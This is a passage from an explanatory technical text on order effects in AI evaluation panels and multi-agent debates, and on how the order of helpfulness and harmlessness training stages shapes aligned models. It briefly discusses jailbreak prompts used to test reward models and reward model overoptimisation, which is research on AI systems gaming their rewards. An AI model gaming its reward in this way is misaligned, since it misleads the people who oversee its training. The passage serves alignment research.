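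Two economics papers from 1992 showed that this can happen even when every member reasons perfectly. Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* gives the example of 100 people choosing between restaurants A and B. They all know that A has a 51 percent chance of being better, and each has an equally reliable private tip. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person can infer that tip, which cancels out her own, so she relies on the 51 percent odds and also chooses A. She would have chosen A whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice. He faces the same decision she did, as does everyone after him, so all 100 people end up at A.

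*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines an informational cascade as the point where a person's choice stops depending on their own information. Its basic model also applies to AI judges who decide in turn whether an answer contains an error. In this example, the prior chance of an error is 50 percent. Each judge's own reading is right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, and each judge sees the earlier verdicts but not the reasons behind them.

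1. The first judge follows its own reading.
2. The second judge does the same if its reading matches the first verdict. If not, the evidence is balanced and it flips a coin.
3. If the first two verdicts agree, the third judge adopts them whatever its own reading. If they differ, they cancel out, and the third judge is in the same position as the first.

Suppose the first two verdicts are "error" and the third judge's own reading is "no error". The first verdict and the third reading are equally strong and cancel out, leaving the second verdict, which is weaker evidence because it may have come from a coin flip. After a first verdict of "error", the second judge repeats it with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 if there is an error, and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 if there isn't. The odds of an error are therefore 0.85 to 0.65, a probability of 57 percent, so the third judge does best to overrule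 its own reading. The fourth judge can work out that the third would say "error" whatever its reading, so it learns nothing from the third verdict and also overrules a reading of "no error".

If each reading is right with probability *p*, the first two judges start a correct cascade with probability *p*(*p* + 1)/2 and a wrong one with probability (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*)/2. Otherwise, with probability *p*(1 − *p*), the process starts again. At 70 percent accuracy these probabilities are 0.595, 0.195 and 0.21, so the eventual chance of a wrong cascade is

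$$\frac{(1-p)(2-p)}{2(1-p+p^2)} = \frac{0.195}{0.79} \approx 24.7\%$$

A majority vote among nine judges who can't see one another's verdicts is wrong 9.9 percent of the time. With three such judges, it is wrong 21.6 percent of the time, which is still better than an endless queue. The queue wastes almost all of its information because a cascade starts after an average of only 2.5 judges.

The coin flips cause some of the errors. If a judge facing balanced evidence follows its own reading instead, a cascade needs a lead of two verdicts, and the chance of a wrong cascade falls to 0.3²/(0.7² + 0.3²), or 15.5 percent. The readings are the only source of randomness in this version, so it isolates the effect of order. If six of nine judges read the answer correctly, a simultaneous vote is always right, but judges voting in turn settle on the wrong verdict in about 11 percent of the possible orders.

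Banerjee points out that people who don't yet know their place in the queue might all agree to keep the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. In the version without coin flips, hiding the first five judges' verdicts from one another lowers the chance of a wrong cascade from 15.5 to 9.9 percent. A developer has even more reason to hide early verdicts than the diners, who each care about their own meal, because the developer needs only the panel's final verdict to be right.

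Cascades are also easy to break. Even after a hundred judges have joined, one published test result that contradicts the cascade and is as reliable as a single judge's reading makes the next judge rely on its own reading again. Bikhchandani and colleagues also consider people who see the information behind earlier choices, not just the choices. Every new signal then joins the common pool, and enough contrary signals eventually change what people do. A ninth judge who could see the eight earlier readings would be wrong 9.9 percent of the time, the same as the vote.

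Language models do not weigh evidence this precisely, and their errors overlap even when they judge separately, so nine real judges would err more than 9.9 percent of the time. But the comparison is a reason to let AI evaluators exchange arguments as well as verdicts.

### Speaking first in a debate

In a multi-agent debate, several language models answer the same question, read one another's answers and reasoning, and revise their own. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) tested whether it matters who speaks first. Each debate had one strong model and two copies of a weaker one. The models spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, and each saw everything written so far, so only the first speaker's opening answer was independent. A majority vote on the last round's answers decided the result. The experiments covered ten pairings of strong and weak models and 798 multiple-choice questions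 from four benchmarks.

To measure influence, they first had each model answer the questions alone. They then kept only the questions on which the strong and weak models disagreed and the debate ended with one of their two answers, about 45 percent of the total. The strong model's influence is the share of these questions on which the debate ended with its answer.

| | Strong model's influence | Debate accuracy |
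|---|---|---|
| Strong model speaks first | 79.8% | 68.8% |
| Strong model speaks last | 58.8% | 66.4% |
| Strong model speaks last, with a prompt to be less agreeable | 68.4% | 68.1% |

Moving the strong model from last to first raised its influence by 21 points but accuracy by only 2.3 points. These figures are compatible because a 21-point shift on 45 percent of the questions affects about 9 percent of all questions, and on some of those the weak model was right or both were wrong. The gain in influence shrank by about 0.4 points for each extra point by which the strong model's accuracy exceeded the weak model's. The gain in accuracy showed no such trend.

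The prompt in the last row described a personality low in agreeableness and told the model to behave accordingly. It recovered nearly half of the lost influence and about 70 percent of the lost accuracy. A prompt to be more agreeable lowered influence by 11.1 points and accuracy by 5.1. *Belief in Authority* (2026) reports a related pattern in evaluation panels, where models cast as experts gained influence by holding their positions while the ordinary members gave way.

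Giving the strong model more influence did not always help. When Xu and colleagues also made the weak models more agreeable, the strong model's influence rose further, to 71.4 percent, but accuracy fell to 67.2 percent. The weak models evidently had some useful objections, which they now raised less often or gave up too soon.

Debate in either order beat the strong model alone, which was right 62.3 percent of the time. That comparison favors debate, because the debaters had twelve turns and the strong model gave a single answer. A simple vote would have been a poor alternative for these teams. The two weak copies ran at a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer each time, so they would usually have outvoted the strong model.

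### When the last answer carries more weight

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, found an advantage for the last position. In their main experiment, ten copies of a model answered a question independently. All ten then read all the answers in a set order and answered again simultaneously. Listing the correct answers last raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on logic puzzles from 70.4 to 81.8 percent, and GPT-4o mini's from 87.2 to 90.4 percent.

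Another test began with a list of forty correct answers and added incorrect ones after them. About twenty incorrect answers were enough to change the result by 50 percent, though this test used only three questions.

Putting the correct answers last requires knowing which answers are correct, so Zhang and colleagues also tried putting the most common answer last. This helped most models and raised one model's accuracy on the logic puzzles from 76.0 to 85.2 percent. But a vote on that model's independent answers scored 86.8 percent, so the new order mostly recovered accuracy that the debate had lost.

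The two results are compatible because order plays a different role in each protocol. Zhang and colleagues' agents had already written their answers, so order determined only where each answer appeared in the text that every agent read. This resembles the effect of earlier material on a single judge. In Xu and colleagues' debates, order changed the answers themselves, because the second speaker wrote after reading the first. Both effects may occur in the same spoken debate. A strong model that speaks last should benefit from having the most recent word when the next round begins, so the 21-point gap is what remains after any such benefit.

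Shuffling saved answers before the agents read them isolates the effect of an answer's position in the text, but measuring the full effect of speaking order requires running a new debate.

The effect of speaking order can also fade during a debate. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) had language models play a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral character, who debated political questions in all six speaking orders. Each debate had opening statements, ten rounds and closing statements, and an AI judge scored every speaker's attitude from 1 to 7. Speaking order significantly changed average attitudes on abortion, climate change and gun violence. Early in the debate, all three characters leaned further right if the Republican spoke first and further left if the Democrat did. By the closing statements, attitudes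 tended to be the same whether a partisan or the neutral character had opened.

This is weak evidence that longer debates correct themselves. The models were playing assigned characters, which gave them a position to return to, and the questions had no right answer to converge on. Announcing the closing statements also made attitudes shift more at the end, which may have hidden any remaining effect of order. In Xu and colleagues' pilot test, agreement and accuracy had largely levelled off by the fourth round, so more rounds would probably not have closed the gap between the two orders.

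### Cascades in parallel worlds

A single debate can't show what would have happened if the first few speakers had answered differently. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) therefore ran the same process many times from the same starting point. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs in separate online markets. Some of these markets showed how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song.

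In the AI version, each agent had an assigned age, gender, country and taste in music. It saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. For each of 13 models, the researchers created 17 separate worlds:

- one independent world, where 1,440 agents saw no information about other agents' choices
- eight weak-influence worlds, where 720 agents acted in turn and saw how many recommendations each song had so far
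- eight strong-influence worlds, which also listed the songs from most to least recommended

This makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in all. A song's share *p*(*i*) is its fraction of all recommendations in a world. To measure how far an influenced world moved from independent judgment, the researchers compared its shares with those in the independent world, *q*(*i*):

$$D = \sum_i p(i) \log \frac{p(i)}{q(i)}$$

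This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of shares are identical and grows the more they differ. It rose significantly for every model under both kinds of influence. It averaged about nine times the human figure from Music Lab under weak influence and about four times under strong influence.

Worlds with visible counts also diverged from one another, producing different favourites from the same songs and the same model. In contrast, when the researchers split the independent agents into two random groups of 720, each song's share was almost the same in both groups. Much of the difference between worlds came from early choices. The choices of the first 30 agents, about 4 percent of a world, predicted the later agents' choices better than the songs' popularity among independent agents did. This held for all 13 models under strong influence and for 12 under weak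 influence. Among people, it held only under strong influence.

People also corrected early mistakes more reliably than the language models did. In 15 of the 16 human worlds with visible counts, choices in the second half matched independent popularity more closely than those in the first half. Under weak influence, the average correlation rose from 0.633 to 0.773. For the language models, the correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change was close to zero under strong influence. The experiment stopped at 720 agents per world, so it could have missed a slower correction.

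More capable models herded less. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between a general capability score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the latter narrowly missed statistical significance. Models without an extended reasoning step diverged 2.4 to 3.2 times as far as those with one. Under strong influence, GPT-5's divergence was close to the human figure, while Gemma 3 4B's was more than eight times that figure. But greater resistance to herding did not guarantee that a population would correct itself after going astray.

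The comparison with people is only approximate, because the human participants listened to recordings and downloaded songs, while the models read lyrics and made recommendations. The comparisons between worlds of the same model are much stronger, since only the visible counts and the list order changed. They do not measure accuracy, because no song is the correct choice. Each agent could assess only four songs. Raising that limit to twelve reduced divergence and unpredictability, but the main patterns remained. An evaluation that shows judges a running tally has the same feedback loop, which a developer can remove by hiding the tally until everyone has voted.

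### What discussion adds to a vote

Discussion can improve individual answers, but it also makes them more alike. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separate these effects with a model in which each agent's belief works like a tally. An agent that starts with a tally of 7 for the right answer and 3 for a wrong one gives the right answer 70 percent of the time. In each round it adds the answers it hears to its tally. If it hears five answers, including its own, from agents like itself, it can expect 3.5 of them to be right, so its expected belief is

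$$\frac{7 + 3.5}{10 + 5} = 0.7$$

A single debate can raise or lower accuracy, but average accuracy across debates stays where it started. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. Choi and colleagues prove this for agents whose belief in the right answer equals the average belief of those they hear, which is the case when identical agents all hear one another.

The vote can still become less accurate, because agents who have heard the same answers tend to make the same mistakes. In the model, this depends on how much weight they give those answers.

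| Panel of five | Accuracy of each agent | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 70% | 83.7% |
| After one round, if each agent's starting belief counts as much as ten answers | 70% | 82.6% |
| After one round, if it counts as much as one answer | 70% | 78.0% |

Choi and colleagues also compared voting with debate on seven benchmarks, using panels of five that revised their answers simultaneously. With Qwen2.5-7B, voting on the initial answers averaged 76.9 percent accuracy. The best form of debate reached 73.8 percent after two rounds and fell to 70.5 percent after five. With Llama 3.1 8B, the vote scored 72.4 percent and the best debate 69.9 percent.

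Debate sometimes beat voting on individual benchmarks. On preference labelling, the task closest to AI evaluation, Llama scored 54.0 percent after five rounds of one debate format, compared with 49.7 percent for the vote. Both scores are close to what guessing between two responses would produce, so they are weak evidence about judges that can do the task. Five agents with different professional roles also did slightly better on medical questions after debating, at 84.2 percent against 82.4 percent. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, debate and voting scored nearly the same on the two benchmarks tested.

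The martingale result depends on right and wrong answers being equally persuasive in proportion to their numbers. More generally, let *a* be the share of agents who are right before a round, *c* the chance that a wrong agent switches to the right answer, and *s* the chance that a right agent abandons it. Average accuracy rises only if

$$(1-a)\,c > a\,s$$

For discussion to improve accuracy, a wrong agent has to be more than 2.3 times as likely to switch as a right one when accuracy starts at 70 percent, and more than nine times as likely when it starts at 90 percent. Discussion is therefore hardest to justify among evaluators who are already accurate, unless the right answer is easy to recognise once someone has explained it.

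Language models often fail this test. In the experiments in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025), models frequently gave up correct answers after reading their peers' reasoning, and accuracy could fall even when the stronger models were in the majority. Hashemi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Qu, Fu and Hu that found models easier to mislead than to correct. They also cite Hussain and Nielbo's tests of 23 models, in which methods that made models resist wrong peers generally made them less receptive to correct ones.

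Hu and colleagues, however, treat debate as inference about underlying concepts and prove that it can beat a majority vote under certain conditions. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) sets this theorem beside the martingale result. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identify two sources of improvement. More varied initial answers raise the chance that at least one agent starts with the right one. Stated confidence helps if agents are more confident when they are right and their peers give confident answers more weight, because average accuracy then tends to rise from round to round.

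Choi and colleagues tested the most favourable case by freezing an agent's answer once it was correct. Average accuracy rose to 82.9 percent after five rounds, well above the vote without debate, but this method requires an answer key. A practical substitute lets an agent keep its answer if it matches the previous round's majority. This raised the two-round average from 73.3 to 76.3 percent, still just below the vote.

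Some newer models rarely change their answers during debate. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), members ended complete debates with their initial option 92.2 to 96.6 percent of the time. When the researchers instructed one member to oppose the other, Qwen3.8-27B's stated support for its earlier position fell from 6.76 to 5.54, but the probability it gave to its chosen option fell by only 2.5 percentage points. Debates between such models carry less risk of a cascade, but they also offer little chance to correct errors. A transcript full of concessions can make the discussion look more productive than it was.

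### Voting before discussion

A developer can keep the benefit of independence by having every evaluator record a verdict and its reasons before seeing anyone else's. The initial verdicts show what the panel would have decided without discussion. On questions with known answers, the developer can count how many right verdicts the discussion overturned and how many wrong ones it corrected. The transcript of a debate in which models take turns cannot provide this baseline, because only the first answer is independent. Xu and colleagues had to collect separate answers from each model to measure influence.

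Whether to discuss the case after the vote depends on what each evaluator knows that the others don't. Suppose nine reviewers examine a program with a security flaw, and each has a 20 percent chance of spotting it. At least one finds it 87 percent of the time, but a majority finds it only 2 percent of the time, so a vote taken before they share their findings would almost always approve the program. If a reviewer who finds the flaw can demonstrate it with a test, the others can run the same test to confirm the flaw or rule out a false alarm.

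No such test exists for many other judgments, such as which of two essays is better or whether a reply is too blunt. Evaluators then have little to exchange except opinions, so the case for keeping the initial vote is stronger. Where discussion seems worthwhile, the developer can pass on the reasons and evidence from the first stage without the names, the tally or the order of the verdicts. This prevents later evaluators from simply joining the majority, although they can still repeat a bad argument.

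If the evaluators differ widely in ability, the developer can weight their initial votes by their accuracy on questions with known answers, so that two weak evaluators don't outvote a better one.

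## Training on one kind of feedback after another

A developer with separate sets of judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness can train a model on both sets together or on one after the other. In sequential training, the model has already changed by the time training on the second set begins, so the order may affect the final model. Joint training has no order, but it still has to resolve conflicts between the two sets.

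### What a joint fit does with disagreement

Fitting one reward model to all the comparisons minimises a sum over them, so their order has no effect, as with the leaderboards earlier. But training software reads the data in batches, so a run that stops early may give more weight to the last batches. A longer run or a reshuffle reduces this effect.

The fitted scores rank answers exactly as the Borda count does when three conditions from Halpern and colleagues all hold: the fit uses the true share of people who prefer each answer in every pair, both answers in a comparison come from the same distribution, and the reward model can give each answer any score. An answer's Borda score is then the chance that a random person prefers it to a rival drawn at random from that distribution. As in the leaderboard fits, each answer's predicted win rate matches its actual one, which here is its Borda score.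 Against the same rivals, the predicted rate rises with the answer's reward, so answers with higher Borda scores have higher rewards.

Many developers reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority label before fitting. The fit then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which is Copeland's rule. In the earlier panel of five judges, three rank the answers a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a. Fitting the raw votes puts b first, but fitting the majority labels puts a first.

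The Borda result also applies to data that mix several goals. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer.

| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agrees with people on helpfulness |
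|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined reward model is not given the goal that applied to each pair, so it learns a compromise that nobody explicitly chose. The balance depends partly on how many comparisons of each kind the developer happened to collect. Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of one. Judging answers by the bottom of that range lowered the rate at which the model preferred harmful answers from 32.1 to 13.4 percent, without changing its agreement on helpfulness.

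A larger reward model does not remove the conflict. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, consider three answers that form a cycle, each beating the next with two thirds of the votes. A reward model that represents two of the answers identically must give them equal scores and predict an even split between them. A model that distinguishes all three still cannot fit the votes perfectly, because each answer would have to score log 2 higher than the next, and score differences around a cycle always add up to zero. Richer features therefore reduce one source of error but expose another. In tests on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest with features of intermediate size.

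### When the order cancels out

Under ideal conditions, sequential training gives the same model in either order. Let π₀(*y*) be the original model's probability of giving answer *y*. The first stage looks for the model π that maximises the average reward *r*₁ minus a penalty for moving away from π₀:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_1(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model back, so it is the reciprocal of the β in the opening section. In this notation, the exact solution given there multiplies each original probability by exp(*r*₁/β) and rescales. If the second stage uses a reward *r*₂ and penalises distance from the first stage's model π₁, then

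$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\, e^{r_1/\beta}, \qquad \pi_2 \propto \pi_1\, e^{r_2/\beta} = \pi_0\, e^{(r_1 + r_2)/\beta}$$

The rewards add up, so swapping the stages doesn't change the final model. A single stage that used the sum of the two rewards would produce the same model. Order still doesn't matter if the stages have different values of β, provided that each reward keeps its own value when the stages swap places.

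The result is different if both stages penalise distance from the original model, because the second optimum is then proportional to π₀ exp(*r*₂/β), which does not contain *r*₁. Suppose a chatbot can refuse a risky request, answer it cautiously or answer it in full. Harmlessness training multiplies the weights of these responses by 4, 2 and 1, and helpfulness training multiplies them by 1, 4 and 5.

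| Training | Refuse | Answer cautiously | Answer in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Both goals in either order, each stage staying near the previous model | 29% | 44% | 27% |
| Harmlessness then helpfulness, both staying near the original | 13% | 39% | 48% |
| Helpfulness then harmlessness, both staying near the original | 64% | 24% | 12% |

A developer can thus create or remove a large order effect by choosing which model the penalty refers to, without changing any judgment.

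### Where the order comes back in

Real training departs from this ideal in several ways, one of which is that stages rarely reach their optimum. The argument still holds if each stage covers the same fraction of the distance in log probabilities, because the rewards still add up. But how far a stage moves the model often depends on where it starts, as in the earlier example where each round moved a model's caution halfway to its target.

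An earlier stage of reinforcement learning can limit what a later stage reinforces, because reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model produces. Suppose the later stage samples eight attempts per prompt. An answer with a 10 percent chance on each attempt appears at least once 57 percent of the time. If the earlier stage has cut that chance to 1 percent, the answer appears only 8 percent of the time, so the later stage has far fewer opportunities to reinforce it.

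The derivation also assumes that training can set the probability of every answer separately. In a real model, the same parameters serve all prompts, so a change that makes one answer more cautious may affect thousands of others. Each stage can find only the best model that its parameters allow, and the result may depend on the starting point. Shared parameters can distort even a joint fit. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and colleagues showing that a reward model can rank one answer above a second even when every person prefers the second. This happens when getting that pair wrong lets the model better fit comparisons that affect the total error more.

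*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) distinguishes offline training, which uses a fixed set of answers, from online training, which collects answers from the model as it changes. Online training avoids teaching a model about answers it would never give, but it adds another source of path dependence, because each stage affects which answers the evaluators see later.

An earlier training stage can reverse a reward ranking even if no evaluator changes their mind, because it changes how often the model produces each answer. In the five-judge example, suppose the model produces a and b equally often. Answer b has a high Borda score because every judge ranks it above c. If c makes up more than a fifth of the model's answers, b gets a higher reward than a. If an earlier stage has reduced c's share to less than a fifth, a gets the higher reward. The judges' rankings and the fitting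 rule are the same in both cases.

### Sequential direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. It turns the formula for the ideal model around. If training multiplies an answer's probability by exp(*r*/β), then the reward can be read from the change in probability, up to a constant that cancels when two answers are compared. For a preferred answer *y*_w and a rejected answer *y*_l, the loss is

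$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)), as before, and π_ref is the reference model that the training stays near. The quantity in the large brackets is the margin. It is positive if training has raised the preferred answer's odds against the rejected one.

*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026) applied DPO to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two stages. It used four datasets with two goals each and trained on the goals in both orders. The second stage used the first stage's model as its reference, so the order would not matter if each stage reached an exact optimum. But DPO often has no such optimum. If each pair of responses has only one label, a flexible enough model can keep lowering the loss indefinitely by widening the margin between the preferred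 and rejected responses, so the result depends on when training stops. In this study, each stage made one pass through its data.

The table shows the average margin relative to the original model, followed by the percentage of test pairs with a positive margin. Fifty percent means no overall change.

| Dataset and order | First goal after stage 1 | First goal after stage 2 | Second goal after stage 2 |
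|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmless, helpful | 0.925 (67.0%) | 0.707 (61.4%) | 0.283 (57.8%) |
| HH-RLHF: helpful, harmless | 0.731 (66.1%) | 0.228 (55.4%) | 0.609 (59.7%) |
| HelpSteer2: verbose, coherent | 4.048 (86.1%) | 3.776 (80.1%) | 1.023 (59.8%) |
| HelpSteer2: coherent, verbose | 0.925 (66.0%) | 0.720 (57.0%) | 3.780 (83.9%) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless, helpful | 14.071 (95.6%) | 16.930 (95.9%) | 1.575 (58.7%) |
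| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful, harmless | 0.622 (67.3%) | 1.230 (57.4%) | 13.184 (95.4%) |
| UltraFeedback: instructions, honesty | 8.195 (85.1%) | 15.114 (87.8%) | 13.572 (86.0%) |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, instructions | 5.331 (82.4%) | 13.114 (84.1%) | 15.745 (87.9%) |

In HH-RLHF, training on harmlessness first gave better final results on both goals, with 61.4 percent for harmlessness and 57.8 percent for helpfulness, compared with 59.7 and 55.4 percent in the opposite order. Harmlessness ended higher in this order even though the later helpfulness training eroded it. The differences of 1.7 and 2.4 points are small, however. With 1,000 test pairs, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the researchers ran each order with only one random seed.

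In HelpSteer2, verbosity and coherence each had a positive margin on more pairs when trained last, as one might expect from forgetting. In UltraFeedback, where the goals were instruction following and honesty, the second stage strengthened the first goal in both orders. These goals evidently favour many of the same answers, since training on instruction following alone gave honesty a positive margin on 84.3 percent of pairs. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, training on harmlessness alone lowered the figure for helpfulness to 38.1 percent.

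On PKU-SafeRLHF, the average margin for helpfulness doubled when training on harmlessness came second, but the share of pairs with a positive margin fell by almost ten percentage points. This can happen when a minority of pairs have very large gains, so the average alone can be misleading. The dataset's harmlessness signal is unusually strong because many of its pairs contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer, and later training on helpfulness did not weaken it.

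Bhandari and colleagues also tracked individual pairs with a measure that adjusts for answer length. In HH-RLHF, harmlessness training reduced the helpfulness margin on about 60 percent of pairs, with the largest drops on the pairs where the model had been most confident. In UltraFeedback, the pairs where the model had been most confident gained the most.

The researchers tested whether forgetting happens because the two goals pull the parameters in opposite directions. They measured the cosine between the gradient of the second goal, the direction in which training was moving the parameters, and the gradient of the first. The cosine is −1 for opposed gradients and 0 for gradients at right angles. The averages ranged from −0.007 to +0.028, so the second stage moved the parameters almost at right angles to the first goal's gradient in all eight runs, including those where performance on the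 first goal fell.

This makes direct conflict between the goals less likely but doesn't rule it out. A step at right angles to the first goal's gradient leaves that goal unchanged only if the step is very small, and hundreds of steps can add up to a large change. Gradients from small batches also contain random variation that pulls the measured cosine towards zero. The researchers took only five to eight measurements per run, over the roughly 1 percent of parameters they trained, and they treat the evidence as suggestive.

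### Safety and helpfulness in agents

The effect of order can also be asymmetric. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained four models to use simulated tools on tasks such as updating a patient's medication. Before this training, the models tended to act at the first opportunity, and one guessed a new dose when the request did not give one. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose.

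Plaut measured how much of the safety gain survived later training on helpfulness. Writing S for the safety score, the persistence is

$$\frac{S(\text{safety, then helpfulness}) - S(\text{helpfulness only})}{S(\text{safety only}) - S(\text{helpfulness only})}$$

A persistence of 1 means the second stage removed none of the first stage's gain, and 0 means it removed all of it. Safety had a persistence of 0.84 after later helpfulness training, at both training strengths Plaut tried. Helpfulness had a persistence of only 0.11 and 0.04 after later safety training. Both orders therefore ended fairly close to the model trained on safety alone, which simple forgetting of the first stage cannot explain.

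One possible reason for the asymmetry is that the helpfulness training was weak in general, which Plaut does not rule out. Staying near the previous model does not explain it, because both second stages stayed near the model they started from. The findings also differ from earlier work on chatbots that refuse harmful requests. Plaut cites experiments by Qi and colleagues (2024) in which further training damaged safety even when the new data were harmless.

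Training on both goals together did not produce a better compromise. Across all the training arrangements, helpfulness fell roughly linearly as safety rose, and the jointly trained models followed the same trend. An agent can in principle score highly on both measures by gathering information before acting, and the training data contained examples of this. But the joint dataset was much smaller than the others, so the comparison is not a fair test of joint training.

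### Choosing the order or reducing its influence

Developers often order the stages by what each one needs from the one before. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends starting with imitation of good examples, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Imitation comes first because reinforcement learning has nothing useful to grade until the model can produce valid attempts. DPO comes second so that politeness and safety limits are in place before reinforcement learning pushes the model strongly towards completing tasks. The reasoning is sensible, but the HH-RLHF results show that a later stage can weaken what an earlier one established.

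Some further evidence favors training on harmlessness before helpfulness. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026), a new training method scored an average of 86.25 percent with harmlessness first and 82.09 percent with helpfulness first. The researchers call the method robust to order because both scores were well above ordinary DPO's, but the four-point gap is still a reason to prefer harmlessness first.

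Training examples for a single goal can also be ordered. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents a method that trains on safety comparisons from easy to hard in three stages and updates the reference model after each stage. One of its baselines uses a fixed easy-to-hard sequence with a single reference model. Comparing the two methods cannot isolate the effect of order, because they also differ in their reference models and in how they sample examples.

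Another approach is to protect the earlier goal during the later stage. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, add the first reward to the second stage with a weight α. The ideal second model is then

$$\pi_2 \propto \pi_1\, e^{(\alpha r_1 + r_2)/\beta} = \pi_0\, e^{((1+\alpha) r_1 + r_2)/\beta}$$

Without the extra term, the two rewards would count equally in either order, but the term makes whichever goal comes first count 1 + α times. This may compensate for forgetting in real training, but in the ideal case it creates an order effect.

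The experiments suggest that Lou and colleagues' method shifts the balance between goals as well as reducing forgetting. With a 13-billion-parameter model, evaluators preferred it to plain sequential DPO on all four test sets. With a 7-billion-parameter model, they preferred it on about 80 percent of helpfulness questions but only 40 to 42 percent of harmlessness questions. The method also beat DPO on a single mixed dataset, but that baseline was poor because it put harmlessness first and ranked pairs of harmless answers at random, which discarded much of the information about helpfulness.

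In *OrthAlign*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) try to prevent interference by restricting the directions in which later training can move the parameters. They break the first stage's update into components, identify the ones with little effect on the first goal, and confine the second update to those. A component with little effect can become important once training enlarges it, so before the second update they enlarge these components artificially and keep only as many as leave the first reward nearly unchanged. They report an average improvement of 13.96 percent over the best competing methods on three goals.

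The method's theoretical guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the proof assumes part of the result. A small step at right angles to the directions that matter for safety leaves the safety score unchanged to a first approximation. For the next approximation, the proof assumes that the score curves upwards or stays flat in every direction, which already rules out a fall. The method also lets the first goal use any direction and later goals only those that remain, so a developer still has to decide which goal should come first.

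*STAGE* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains on 15 goals, adding them one at a time and keeping every earlier goal active. A short trial run measures how quickly each goal's score improves and how much it fluctuates. The method starts with goals that improve slowly or fluctuate widely, such as creativity and reasoning quality. It adds a new goal when the scores of all the active ones have stayed close to their recent best, or when a time limit runs out. Within each stage, it gives the most weight to the goals on which an answer scores worst.

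The last stage includes all 15 goals, so its objective is the same whatever order they were added in. The order affects only the model that the last stage starts from. This may explain why ethical compliance could safely be among the last goals added, although the evidence above favours putting harmlessness first. That evidence comes from training in which feedback on the first goal stopped when feedback on the second began.

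Averaged over 16 benchmarks, the method raised a small Qwen model's score from 32.78 to 44.81 and a larger Llama model's from 52.38 to 62.93. Both scores were more than five points above the best competing method. The competitors included training on one goal after another, from easy to hard and in reverse. Those sequential methods stop training on each goal when they move to the next, so the results do not show how much of the advantage comes from the order and how much from keeping earlier goals active. Tong and colleagues found, however, that swapping a few goals of medium difficulty made little difference.

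### Repeated rounds of reward modelling

Training can also pursue the same goal over several rounds. As a language model learns to score well, it starts producing answers unlike those its reward model was trained on, and some get high scores that people would not give them. This is called reward model overoptimisation. The usual response is to collect comparisons of the new answers, train a new reward model and repeat.

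Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied what each round of RLHF should carry over from earlier rounds. They ran four rounds with a language model of 410 million parameters and reward models of 70 or 160 million. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judges so that they could measure the smaller ones' errors.

| What carries over | Options tested | Most robust choice |
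|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Latest round, a sample from every round, or all of them | All of them |
| Reward models | Latest one, an average of their scores or parameters, or the lowest of their scores | Little difference with the smaller size |
| Language model | Continue from the latest, move part of the way towards it, or restart from the original | Restart from the original |

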